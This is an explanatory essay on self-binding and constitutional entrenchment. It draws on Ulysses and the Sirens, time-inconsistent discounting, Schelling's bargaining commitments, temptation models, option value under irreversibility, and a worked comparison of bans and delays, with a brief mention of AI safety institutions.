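# Precommitment and constitutional entrenchment as ways to protect future choice

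## What do self-binding and constitutional entrenchment mean?

Precommitment, also called self-binding, means acting now to remove a later option, or to make it harder or less attractive, so that one will not take it. Someone who puts savings into an account that stays locked until retirement is precommitting. Entrenchment means making a legal rule or institution harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority, a delay or several votes, or by banning amendment. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers often discuss the two together because many of them have seen a constitution as a people's way of binding itself.

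### Ulysses at the mast

The stock example of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919). The goddess Circe warns Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, that sailors who hear the Sirens' song never get home. She tells him to plug his men's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the men should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope.

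Ulysses explains all this to the crew in advance. In their song, the Sirens promise that whoever listens will go away wiser. He wants to stop, and signals with his eyebrows for the men to free him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, get up and tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

The episode has every part that a precommitment needs. The earlier chooser is Ulysses on the open sea, who wants to get home, and the later one is Ulysses within earshot of the Sirens, who wants to stop. On the open sea he can predict what he will choose near the island, and he thinks that choice a disaster. The ropes are his commitment device, the means that enforces a precommitment. He also relies on his sailors as enforcers, since any of them with a knife could cut him loose. The wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the song.

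### Elster's definition

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built a general account on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a study of how people who know they are weak can still get, indirectly, what a fully rational person would get directly. Elster set five conditions on binding oneself:

1. A person acts at an earlier time, t1, in order to make it more likely that she will carry out some decision at a later time, t2. A storm that happened to blow the ship past the island would have saved Ulysses, but he would not have bound himself.
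2. If the act changes the options open at t2, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one.
3. The act sets up a causal process in the outside world, which excludes a mere resolution.
4. The act meets less resistance than the later decision would have met without it. Standing still for the ropes in quiet water is easier than sailing past the song.
5. The person does something, as opposed to leaving something undone.

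The philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, restates Elster's conditions in terms of sets. Let F be the options a person would have at t2 if she did nothing, and F′ the options she has after binding herself. She has committed herself if F′ is a proper subset of F (binding removed at least one option and added none) and if binding was the easier course. Verbeek then objects that this is too narrow. A man who attends an evening lecture to keep himself out of a bar seems to have bound himself, but his new options are not a subset of the old ones because they include the lecture. The objection works against the set formula but not against Elster's second condition, which excludes only an F′ that contains all of F, since the lecture-goer's F′ lacks the bar. Verbeek also thinks the definition should not mention the ease of binding, since ropes hold a man whether or not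 he found it easy to submit to them. That seems right as a point of definition, though the condition does explain why people would choose to bind themselves.

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), Elster later listed more ways for people to bind themselves: they can remove an option, make it harder or more expensive to choose, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) also counts a smoker's agreement to pay her partner a small fee for every cigarette as self-binding. The wider list matters for law because most constitutional rules leave change possible and only make it slower or harder.

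People can also precommit to influence others, not only to guard against their own weakness. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. Ulysses's precommitment is nonstrategic because he restrains his own later self. A general who burns the bridge behind his army acts strategically, because he wants the enemy to see that he cannot retreat.

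### Plans, promises and limits imposed by others

A plan also guides later choices, but it leaves every option in place. In Verbeek's retelling, Ulysses is an office worker walking home past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He could take another street, which would be a commitment device, or he could decide to wave and walk on. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, Verbeek argues that this decision also commits him. He can still walk into the bar, but he has no good reason to reconsider unless he learns something new. Critics answer that nobody can create a reason for doing something merely by deciding to do it. Verbeek replies that people sometimes do create reasons this way, and that it is harmless.

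Whoever is right, a plan works through the planner's own judgment. It is little help to someone who will be unable to act on that judgment when the time comes, and for such a person Verbeek too recommends a device. Other people should use neither a plan nor a device. Verbeek imagines an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive but can foresee that his tastes will change, because he has noticed that slightly older boys feel differently. He has no ground for thinking the later tastes mistaken, and so no reason to bind his sixteen-year-old self. To justify binding, the earlier chooser needs some reason to distrust the later one beyond the prediction that they will disagree.

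Promises are different again, and there is one in the same book of Homer's poem. After the Sirens, the crew insist on landing on the island where the sun god Helios keeps his cattle. Circe has warned Ulysses that harming the herd will bring ruin, so he makes the men swear to leave it alone. They keep the oath until a month of contrary winds uses up their food. Then Eurylochus, one of the two men who had tightened the ropes, argues that drowning is better than starving. The men slaughter the best of the herd, Zeus wrecks the ship, and none of them gets home. The oath had given them a reason to abstain but had left the cattle within reach, with nobody there to stop them. It also faced a harder test than the ropes, since it had to last through weeks of hunger rather than one song. A promise becomes a commitment device when someone can impose a penalty for breaking it. Verbeek's office worker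 could leave a large sum with a friend, who may keep it if the worker goes into the bar.

A limit imposed by others can look exactly like a precommitment, but a precommitment is chosen by the person it binds. If Ulysses's crew had tied him to the mast against his will, he would have been their prisoner. It is usually easy to tell whether an individual chose a limit. This is harder with a constitution, because the people who live under it decades later are mostly not the people who wrote it. Elster, who had once compared constitutions to individual precommitment, later rejected the comparison.

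### The scale of entrenchment

Legal rules differ greatly in how hard they are to change. Ordinary statutes are the easiest, because a legislature can repeal them by the same kind of majority that passed them. Israel has no single written constitution, and much of its basic law is as easy to change as an ordinary statute. According to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a survey of amendment rules around the world, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, can pass a "Basic Law" by a simple majority, like any other law.

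A few Israeli provisions need a supermajority. Extending the Knesset's own term takes 80 of its 120 members. The situation is close to the one in Homer, because legislators can foresee that a later majority that expects to lose an election will want to postpone it. A supermajority requirement must also protect itself, or a smaller majority can repeal it. Since 2018, changing Israel's ban on transferring authority over Jerusalem to a foreign body has taken 80 votes, but the article that sets this requirement can be repealed with 61. A bare majority of members could therefore repeal the requirement first and the ban afterwards.

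Other countries rely on delay. The Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical wording, with a general election in between. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* says the delay is meant to give legislators time to think through the consequences. Its length depends on how soon the election and second vote follow the first vote. When Sweden wrote a right to abortion into its constitution in 2026, the two votes were less than six months apart, on 20 May and 11 November, according to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026).

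When a constitution requires repeated votes, the votes can differ. In Belgium, an outgoing parliament decides by absolute majority which provisions are open to revision. After an election, the new parliament must approve the text by two-thirds, with two-thirds of members present. Greece requires three-fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in the other, in either order. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* notes that a government that expects to win the election will therefore secure the three-fifths majority beforehand if it can, while one that expects to lose is likely to leave that requirement to its successor.

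The strongest form of entrenchment is the unamendable clause, a provision that the constitution says may never be amended. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 rules out any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity, the democratic and federal character of the state, or its division into *Länder*. No majority, however large, can lawfully change these without replacing the constitution. González-Ricoy notes that the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wanted the United States to entrench its basic rights in the same way.

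These steps have no fixed order of difficulty. Whether two-thirds at one sitting is harder to reach than half at two depends on how the parties divide the seats. Legislators can also combine the steps, as Sweden has just done. On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag gave final approval to a new amendment rule, set out in *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026), a Riksdag committee report on protecting democracy and the courts. An amendment will now need at least half of all members in the first vote and at least two-thirds in the second, with an election still required between the votes.

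### Who holds the ropes

Entrenchment, like Ulysses's self-binding, needs an enforcer, and courts are the most familiar one. González-Ricoy defines constitutional rights by two features: a constitution that is difficult to amend and judges who can review ordinary statutes against it. Of the 106 constitutions ratified between 1985 and 2008, González-Ricoy reports, 101 gave courts the final word in such review. The American dispute over flag burning illustrates this power. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that burning the flag is protected speech. Congress then passed a statute punishing it, which the Court struck down. After that, only a constitutional amendment could allow the punishment, and one attempt to pass an amendment failed in the Senate by a single vote.

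Voters enforce constitutional entrenchment wherever an election falls between two votes on an amendment. In 1965 Belgium's governing coalition won the first vote on a set of constitutional reforms but lost its supermajority at the election, and the second vote never took place.

Rival chambers and parties can also restrain a government. Czech amendments need three-fifths of both houses, and a proposed right to use firearms in defence of the state passed the lower house easily before falling seven votes short in the Senate. By 2021, elections had cut the Social Democrats from 25 of the Senate's 81 seats to three, and a second attempt to put gun rights in the constitution succeeded. The threshold was the same, but fewer senators were willing to use it to block the change. This weakens the comparison with Ulysses, whose crew had wax in their ears, because judges, voters and senators hear the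 same arguments as the government they are supposed to restrain and may come to agree with it.

### The puzzle

Both practices limit what somebody may later do, which is usually a loss. Elster grants at the start of *Ulysses Revisited* that most people would rather have more money, more possible jobs and a wider choice of marriage partners than less of each. Yet defenders of self-binding and entrenchment say that they protect choice. Ulysses could do almost nothing while he was bound to the mast, but he was the only man aboard who heard the Sirens' song. The Riksdag describes its new rule as protection for democracy, although its direct effect is to limit what a future majority of elected members can change. The Sweden Democrats opposed the rule and wanted a referendum on it, but the Riksdag refused.

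The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom González-Ricoy quotes, thought only a demagogue could call it undemocratic for a people's long-term decisions and general principles to limit a temporary majority. His view assumes that the long-term decisions belong to the same people as the temporary majority, and that they are better than what that majority wants. A legislator who has lost a vote under a rule she never chose may doubt both assumptions.

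The same puzzle now arises for AI safety institutions. These are rules or bodies meant to limit dangerous AI development, such as a regulator, a testing requirement, a treaty or a binding company policy. Companies and governments competing over AI may accept a limit and later have strong reasons to drop it, but a limit that nobody can drop may turn out to be wrong.

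## How can giving up an option leave more to choose from later?

Defenders of self-binding start from the fact that people do not take every option they have. A saver who could leave her money alone until retirement may know that she will not. A list of her options then misrepresents what can still happen to her, and removing the option to withdraw early may let her retire with savings she would otherwise have spent.

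### Plans that fail though nothing has changed

The economist Strotz (1956) asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* whether a person would follow her best spending plan if she were free to reconsider it later. He found that she would usually abandon it, even if she learned nothing new and all her forecasts came true. Time inconsistency means preferring one plan in advance and another when the time comes to act, without having learned anything new.

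Suppose a woman can have 6 units of money on day 1 or 10 units on day 2, and she values any reward she has to wait for at half its amount.

| | 6 units on day 1 | 10 units on day 2 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on day 0 | 3 | 5 | the 10 units |
| Judged on day 1 | 6 | 5 | the 6 units |

On day 0 both rewards lie in the future, so she halves them, valuing the 6 units at 3 and the 10 at 5, and plans to wait for the 10. On day 1 the 6 units are available immediately and count in full, while the 10 still count as only 5, so she takes the 6. If she foresees this on day 0, she should pay up to 2 units that day for a device that forces her to wait, since that is the difference between the two rewards as she then values them. If the fee were due on day 1, she would halve that too and agree to as much as 4. Strotz saw the same preference for delayed sacrifices in the US Army's practice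 of offering volunteers a leave that began on the day they enlisted.

Impatience alone does not cause the reversal. If every further day of waiting halved a reward again, the 10 units would be worth 2.5 on day 0 and the 6 units would be worth 3, so she would plan to take the 6 and would still take them on day 1. Strotz proved that in his model people keep to their plans only if they discount in this steady way, giving a reward t days off a weight of kᵗ for some constant k. With any other weights, the relative weight of two dates changes as they come closer. In the table, day 2 has the same weight as day 1 when she looks ahead from day 0, but half the weight once day 1 arrives.

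Four decades later Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), expressed the reversal in a form that is easier to calculate with. A reward now has a weight of 1, and rewards one, two and three periods away have weights of βδ, βδ² and βδ³. The factor δ discounts steadily with each period of delay, while a β below 1 reduces the weight of every reward that is not immediate. The example above sets β at one half and δ at 1. The economists Phelps and Pollak had earlier devised the formula to describe how a generation weighs its own interests against those of its descendants. Laibson applied it to a single person because psychologists had found discounting of roughly this shape in experiments on animals and people. Beyond saving and spending, Shefrin (2025) also counts people as inconsistent if they decide beforehand which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events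 unfold.

The most Laibson's consumer can do to lock her money away is put it into an asset that takes one period to sell, but that may be enough to make her wait. If the 6 units reach her a day after she asks for them, on day 1 she is choosing between 6 tomorrow and 10 tomorrow. She values these at 3 and 5, so she waits for the 10. A lender who offered her instant cash against the asset would remove this protection, even though he would only be adding to her options. Laibson suggests that this kind of financial innovation may have helped lower the American savings rate.

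People seem willing to give up money for such limits. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, though this meant losing interest he could have used. Laibson reports that US households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets at the end of 1994, more than two-thirds of it in forms that are hard to turn into cash, such as pensions and houses. That figure is weak evidence of a wish to be bound, since a house is also somewhere to live and many pensions bring tax relief.

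### Outcomes on paper and outcomes within reach

Someone who cannot bind herself can instead choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. Her own future disobedience then limits her much as her budget does. Her reachable outcomes are those that can still happen given how the later chooser will behave, and they may be far fewer than the outcomes that would be possible if she followed any plan she made.

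In the example, she nominally has two options, but she can reach only the 6 units. Binding herself makes the 10 units the only reachable outcome instead. This is an improvement, since she prefers the 10 units on day 0, but it doesn't give her more to choose from. Having a lock available does, because on day 0 she can then get either reward by deciding whether to use it. Once she has used the lock, she can get only the 10 units.

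In other cases, binding oneself leaves more to choose from later. Suppose an eighteen-year-old woman inherits a fund. At twenty she will be able to spend it all on a year of travel or keep it until she is twenty-five, when it will pay for her to train as a nurse, a carpenter or a pilot. She can predict that she would spend it at twenty, so she considers a trust that forbids this.

| | Her options at twenty | Outcomes open on paper | Reachable outcomes |
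|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on spending | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ban on spending | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The ban takes away a choice at twenty, but without it she would never have reached the point, at twenty-five, of choosing a career with the fund. By the usual measure she has still lost something, because the ban reduces the outcomes on paper from four to three.

The figure of three depends on treating her last choice as open. If she already knew at eighteen that she would become a nurse, strict counting would give one reachable outcome with or without the ban. She may know how she behaves with ready cash but not yet know which work will suit her, so one choice can be predictable when the other isn't. Anyone who recommends a ban on these grounds should be able to show that this difference exists.

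The comparison also changes if she will only probably spend the fund. If there is a 90 per cent chance that she would spend it, all four outcomes are still possible without the ban, so simply counting them now favours having no ban. But the ban raises her chance of having a choice of three careers from 10 to 100 per cent. If the chance of spending were only 10 per cent, the ban would raise that chance from 90 to 100 per cent, and she would give up the option of travel for a much smaller gain.

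Spending the fund is sometimes the right choice. Suppose that keeping it is worth 10 units to her, wasting it 4, and spending it in a medical emergency 40, and that such an emergency comes up one time in ten. Under a ban without exceptions, she loses 30 units in an emergency, or 3 on average. When there is no emergency, she gains 6 units if the ban stops her from wasting the money. The ban leaves her better off on average only if she would otherwise waste the fund in more than about 56 per cent of the cases without an emergency. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people do not bind themselves more often.

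### Promises and threats

Binding oneself can also change what other people are willing to do. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because a company that no one could sue would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract. A company or government that gives up the option of defaulting without penalty can get a loan, which it can use in many ways.

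In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Johanna Thoma retells an example from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they helped each other harvest than if they worked alone, but each would do best by receiving help and giving none. Farmer A's field ripens first, and once his crop is in, he has no reason to help farmer B. B knows this, so he doesn't help A, and both men harvest alone. Of the four possible combinations of helping and not helping, only this one is reachable. If A could sign a contract with a stiff penalty for not returning the favour, B would help him. A could then choose between a shared harvest and a solitary one by signing or not signing.

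Such a device is not always available. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would promise not to inform on him. Nothing would hold the prisoner to his promise once he was free, so the kidnapper is afraid to let him go. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the prisoner informed on him.

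Threats need binding too, when carrying them out would hurt the person who makes them, and so do many positions in bargaining. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay as much as $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Paying even a dollar more would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, he can take $16,000 or lose the sale. (He might also pay the third party a little to call it off, so the buyer had better choose someone who is hard to find.)

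The bet gains the house buyer money at the seller's expense, but it leaves fewer possible outcomes. The two men could have settled on any of a range of prices before the bet, and now only one is possible. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept nothing below $19,000, there can be no sale, even though both men wanted one. Unlike most promises, threats and final offers don't need the other side's agreement, so two people who make them at the same time can rule out outcomes that both wanted.

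People are sometimes safer without the power to commit themselves. Schelling's example is the compulsory secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot sell his vote, which may annoy him, but nobody can effectively threaten him into voting a certain way either. Similarly, some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock, so a robber would gain little by threatening him.

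### More choice, or only a better result?

Whether self-binding increases choice depends on how choice is measured. The simplest measure considered by economists who study freedom of choice is the number of options on a menu. If we count the options she has at twenty, the ban on spending the fund reduces them from two to one. If we count the outcomes she can reach, the ban increases them from one to three. Counting also ignores how much the options differ, so it ranks three nearly identical jobs in the same office above a choice between medicine and a life at sea.

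Weighing options by their value avoids this, but the usual way of doing so gives almost no weight to freedom. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) explain that the standard chooser in economics judges a menu by its best item alone, so dropping a worse item can never help her. If she already knows which of three careers is best, having all three is worth no more to her than having that one. The other two add value only while she is unsure, so the fund's value as a source of choice again depends on what she does not yet know.

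Gul and Pesendorfer then describe a chooser who does gain from a shorter menu. In the morning she wants a vegetarian lunch, but she knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger. She would most like a restaurant with only the vegetarian dish, next a restaurant with both, and least one with only the hamburger. They represent the value of a menu A as

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the items on the menu. Here u measures how good an item is when nothing tempts her and v how tempting it is. She picks the item with the highest u + v, and then pays for having resisted the most tempting one.

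For example, suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the dish is worth 10 to her. With both on the menu, she still orders the dish, since its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but having to resist the hamburger reduces the menu's value by 3, to 7. Removing the hamburger therefore makes her better off by 3, even though she eats the same lunch. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would order it, since its u + v would be 12, and the menu would be worth 4.

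When the temptation is weaker, removing the hamburger gives her relief but no new outcome, so she gains only in welfare. When it is stronger, removing the hamburger replaces one reachable lunch with another, as the lock did with the 10 units. Neither case gives her more to choose from, unlike the fund, which leaves three careers to pick from, or the loan, which the borrower can spend as it likes. Self-binding can therefore be wise without protecting choice, and showing that it protects choice requires a case like the fund or the loan.

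The model assumes that two menus combined are no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), object that this assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations may add up, so that a menu with two of them is worse than a menu with either one alone. This would strengthen the case for short menus, but again because they are more comfortable, not because they give the chooser more freedom.

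Whether giving up an option leaves more choice depends on whose choice is counted. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day, so they can say without qualification that giving up an option makes her better off. Strotz's earlier and later choosers want different things, and he compared them to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest brother divides the income from an estate and then dies, and the next one takes over. If the oldest ties up the money in a trust, his brothers can no longer divide it as they want, so an outsider cannot easily call the trust a gain for the family's freedom.

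The earlier self is not always wiser. Buying on credit also binds a person's later self, but to pay for a pleasure she has already had, and Strotz asked whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for some immediate satisfaction. He tentatively suggested trusting people's decisions about dates that are still a couple of years away. The fund fits this well because at eighteen she is choosing between her interests at twenty and at twenty-five, and neither is close enough to tempt her.

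### Keeping to a plan without ropes

Some philosophers think that a fully rational person would not need any of these devices. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, calls precommitment second best because it uses up resources, flexibility and freedom. Suppose a lock in the first example uses up 1 unit. A myopic chooser plans to wait for the 10 units but then takes the 6. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, uses the lock and ends up with 9. McClennen's resolute chooser waits as planned without a lock and gets all 10.

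McClennen attributes the need for precommitment to an assumption he calls separability, which requires a person to decide at each point as if she had just arrived there with no past and no plan. Someone who reasons this way cannot cooperate with her later self, so she can only outmanoeuvre it. McClennen thinks she should judge the plan as a whole instead. Like Verbeek, he accepts that someone whose will fails completely, as under an addictive drug, still needs to be bound. His argument applies only to a Ulysses who can still reason but whose preferences have changed.

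Verbeek's office worker walks past the bar because he has decided to. To explain why he should defer to his earlier plan, Verbeek uses a comparison by the philosopher Govert den Hartogh. A sensible patient follows her doctor's orders because the doctor is better placed to judge. Similarly, the worker may have judged his evening better from a distance than he can with his friends shouting from the door. On this view, he has reason to change his mind if he learns something new or if he no longer runs much risk of a last-minute mistake. Ropes would hold him in either case, so anyone who may need to change course is better off with a plan they can stick to than with a rope.

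Thoma doubts that resolute choice can be justified in this way if rationality means serving one's own preferences. In her example, someone about to take a coffee break prefers watching one episode of a television series to watching none, and none to two. After the first episode they would want a second, but later they would wish they had stopped at one. If they foresee this, they watch nothing, even though they prefer one episode to none at every moment. It seems that resolve would have let them watch just one episode, which they otherwise cannot do, without any sacrifice.

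The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a person should keep an assurance if she will do better by keeping it than if she had never given it. This may work for the two farmers, whose preferences never change. A prefers a shared harvest to a solitary one both before and after B helps him. But during the coffee break, the person's preferences do change. After one episode, the policy that best satisfies them is one that lets her watch the second. If those new preferences decide what is rational, nobody has shown that she should stop. If something more lasting decides it, such as her real interest in getting her work done, then stopping was the right choice all along, and she didn't need a theory of resolutions to justify it.

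This is a good objection to deriving resolve from preferences alone. It is weaker against Verbeek's version, which relies on the later judgment being less reliable and not merely different. But even a sound argument for keeping a plan does not make anyone keep it. Verbeek makes a similar point against the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who held that a genuine decision removes the other option. If it did, people could cure weakness of will just by deciding.

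The psychiatrist George Ainslie has proposed that resolve could work as a bargain among a person's successive selves, similar to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the woman in the first example expects to face the same choice again some months later, and believes on day 1 that she will choose then as she chooses now. Taking the smaller reward both times is worth 6 plus 3, or 9, to her, while waiting both times is worth 5 plus 5, or 10. So she waits, without a lock or any change in how she discounts. The bargain is fragile because it depends on her believing that one lapse will lead to another, and she can always tell herself that today is an exception.

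Other people cannot see whether someone has resolved to keep a promise. Schelling remarks that saying "cross my heart" would be enough in a society where everyone treated the words as absolutely binding. Without such a convention, a kidnapper cannot tell a prisoner who would keep silent after release from one who would not, and has to treat them alike. A record of good behaviour, built up in small steps, can sometimes replace a contract. If two people are each willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does the same, they can pay in small instalments, so that each sees whether the other has paid before risking the next one.

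## How strict should a commitment be when the future is uncertain?

The trust that keeps an eighteen-year-old from squandering her inheritance could also keep her from paying for an operation. People make commitments before they know what they will face, so their later selves may be better informed as well as more easily tempted. How strict a commitment should be depends on whether the better information or the temptation matters more.

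### What an open option is worth

Suppose a woman is booking a restaurant for next week and thinks she is equally likely to want fish or meat. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other one 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is therefore worth 7 to her on average, but a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. The economist David Kreps analysed people like her in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). They never prefer part of a menu to the whole, and they may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps showed that such people can always be described as unsure of their future tastes but sure that they will pick the best item once they know them.

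Gul and Pesendorfer's diner wants the hamburger off the menu because she expects to be tempted at noon and doesn't trust herself to resist. Kreps's chooser expects to learn more before deciding, and so prefers to keep options open.

Environmental economists reached a similar result about acts that nobody can undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in another paper of the same year, studied irreversible investments whose future benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument for a tract of land and two periods. Developing the land in the first period settles the matter for good. Preserving it leaves the choice open until the second period, when the owner knows what each course is worth. If P and D are the second-period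 benefits of preserving and developing, the option value, meaning the value of keeping the choice open because better information may arrive, is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E stands for the expected value. The term on the left is what the owner can expect from choosing after the news, and the term on the right is what she can expect from choosing before it. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore the news. It does not depend on any dislike of risk either.

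The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook of cost-benefit analysis, applies the idea to a forest that a government could turn into farmland. In its example, preserving the forest in both periods is worth 320 if the forest proves valuable, perhaps for its genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Preserving it first and farming it later is worth 140. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely and that farming the land from the start is worth 200.

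| | Forest proves valuable | Forest proves ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert it now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Preserve it for good | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Wait, then choose | 320 | 140 | 230 |

A government that had to make a permanent decision today would convert the forest, since 200 is more than 190. If it can wait and find out what the forest is worth, it should, because learning adds 40 to the value of leaving the trees standing, which is enough to reverse the decision. If nobody could ever find out, waiting would add nothing, and the government might as well convert the forest now. Fisher explains that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns, and that learning has value only because she can still act on it.

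She must also act on it well. Suppose a later government would convert even a valuable forest half the time, because it needs money before an election. Waiting is then worth only 185 on average, less than preserving the forest for good. The 230 in the table describes an outcome that is open on paper but not within reach. (Converting the forest at once now looks best of all, so distrust of a successor can also lead people to use something up before the successor gets it.)

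Estimates of option value vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 respondents about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of giving up a year to learn more was over three-quarters of what people would pay on average for the improvement. Neither study supports a general rule that option value is large enough to decide the matter.

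### Rules can be irreversible too

Option value counts against entrenching the forest's protection as well as against felling the forest, because both are hard to undo. If the forest proves ordinary, a constitutional ban on felling it leaves the country with 60 when it could have had 140.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the conflict between acting early and waiting in pollution policy. Damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But a policy also has sunk costs, which nobody can recover if the policy turns out to be unnecessary, and this is a reason to wait. For example, a power company cannot get back the money it spent installing scrubbers in its chimneys.

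In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can cut emissions to zero for good by paying a cost that is entirely sunk. The harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably from year to year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the cut as soon as expected harm reaches the cost of preventing it. Pindyck shows that the government should hold out for a higher level of harm, equal to the ordinary threshold multiplied by γ/(γ − 1). If harm has no upward or downward trend, γ is

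γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²),

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and yearly fluctuations of 20 per cent, γ is 2, so harm must reach twice the ordinary threshold. With fluctuations of 10 per cent it must exceed the threshold by about 42 per cent.

Those figures depend on the policy's cost being sunk from the day the government adopts it. Pindyck reports several results by the economist Charles Kolstad on what changes when it is not. If pollution is permanent and the policy has no sunk cost, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. If some of the cost is sunk, uncertainty may justify either more or less pollution. In a model of economic growth in which people learn about an unknown quantity, Kolstad found that temporary emission cuts were better than permanent ones.

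A reversible rule against an irreversible act has a large advantage. After a ten-year moratorium on felling, a government can still keep the forest if it proves valuable or clear it for farmland if it does not. A permanent rule needs another justification, most obviously that later governments might lift a temporary rule for bad reasons. Anyone who makes a permanent rule for this reason must estimate how often that would happen.

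Reversibility is also a matter of degree. The OECD notes that a new forest may grow on abandoned farmland and look much like the old one, though its ecology will differ. Likewise, repealing a logging moratorium does not bring back a sawmill that closed because of it.

### A ban, a delay or no rule

A small model brings the two considerations together. Someone is deciding today whether to restrict an act that a later chooser may want to take. With chance q, the act will turn out to be right, in which case the later chooser would take it and gain G. Otherwise it will be wrong, but she will take it in error with chance t, at a loss of L. A ban prevents every such error and sacrifices every such gain, so it is better than no rule if

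(1 − q)tL > qG.

If t is 0.4, L is 20 and G is 50, a ban is worthwhile only when the act has less than about a 14 per cent chance of being right. At 10 per cent, the ban prevents expected losses of 7.2 and forgoes expected gains of 5. At 20 per cent, it prevents expected losses of 6.4 and forgoes expected gains of 10.

A compulsory delay is another alternative to a ban, besides having no rule. Suppose it would prevent three-quarters of the errors but reduce the gain by 10 whenever the act was right, because the gain would come late. If the act has a 20 per cent chance of being right, the delay prevents expected losses of 4.8 and reduces the expected gain by 2. The following table gives the net benefit of each rule compared with having none.

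| Chance that the act is right | Ban | Delay | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8 | 5.7 | ban |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 | delay |
| 20% | −3.6 | 2.8 | delay |
| 40% | −15.2 | −0.4 | no rule |

If the act has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the ban is better than no restriction but only half as good as the delay. With these figures, the ban is best only when that chance is below about 5 per cent, and the delay is best from there up to 37.5 per cent. Anyone who compares a ban only with complete freedom will therefore sometimes choose a ban when a delay would be better.

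The size of the possible loss can change this. If L were 2,000, the quarter of errors that slip through the delay would do so much harm that the ban would be best unless the act had at least an 83 per cent chance of being right. A delay suits mistakes that people can survive a few times. For an irreparable disaster, a ban is best in the model even when the act would probably have been right, as long as the later chooser is as error-prone as assumed here.

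The value of a delay also depends on why people make mistakes. Laibson's consumer was biased towards immediate rewards, and a one-day wait for the money corrected her choice completely. Ulysses's crew, on the island with the sun god's cattle, grew hungrier every day, so a longer wait would not have helped them. In the model, at a 20 per cent chance, a delay that stopped only a quarter of the errors would prevent losses of 1.6 but cause losses of 2, which makes it worse than no rule. In an emergency, waiting may do almost as much harm as never acting. With the original figures, at a 20 per cent chance, the delay stops being worthwhile once waiting loses more than 24 of the 50 units at stake.

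The person making the rule may also expect to learn more about q, the chance that the act is right. Suppose she thinks q is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 38 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, so if she must fix one rule permanently, she should choose the delay, for a net benefit of 2.8. If she can review the rule after learning the true value of q, she will choose the ban at 2 per cent and no rule at 38 per cent, for an average net benefit of 3.4. The extra 0.6 is the option value of a rule that can change. It disappears if the reviewers are subject to the temptation that the rule was meant to control.

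### Setting a floor

Many commitments are about how much of something to do, such as spending, rather than whether to do it. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) asked which spending levels a person should leave open to a later self who wants to spend too much but also knows something the earlier self does not.

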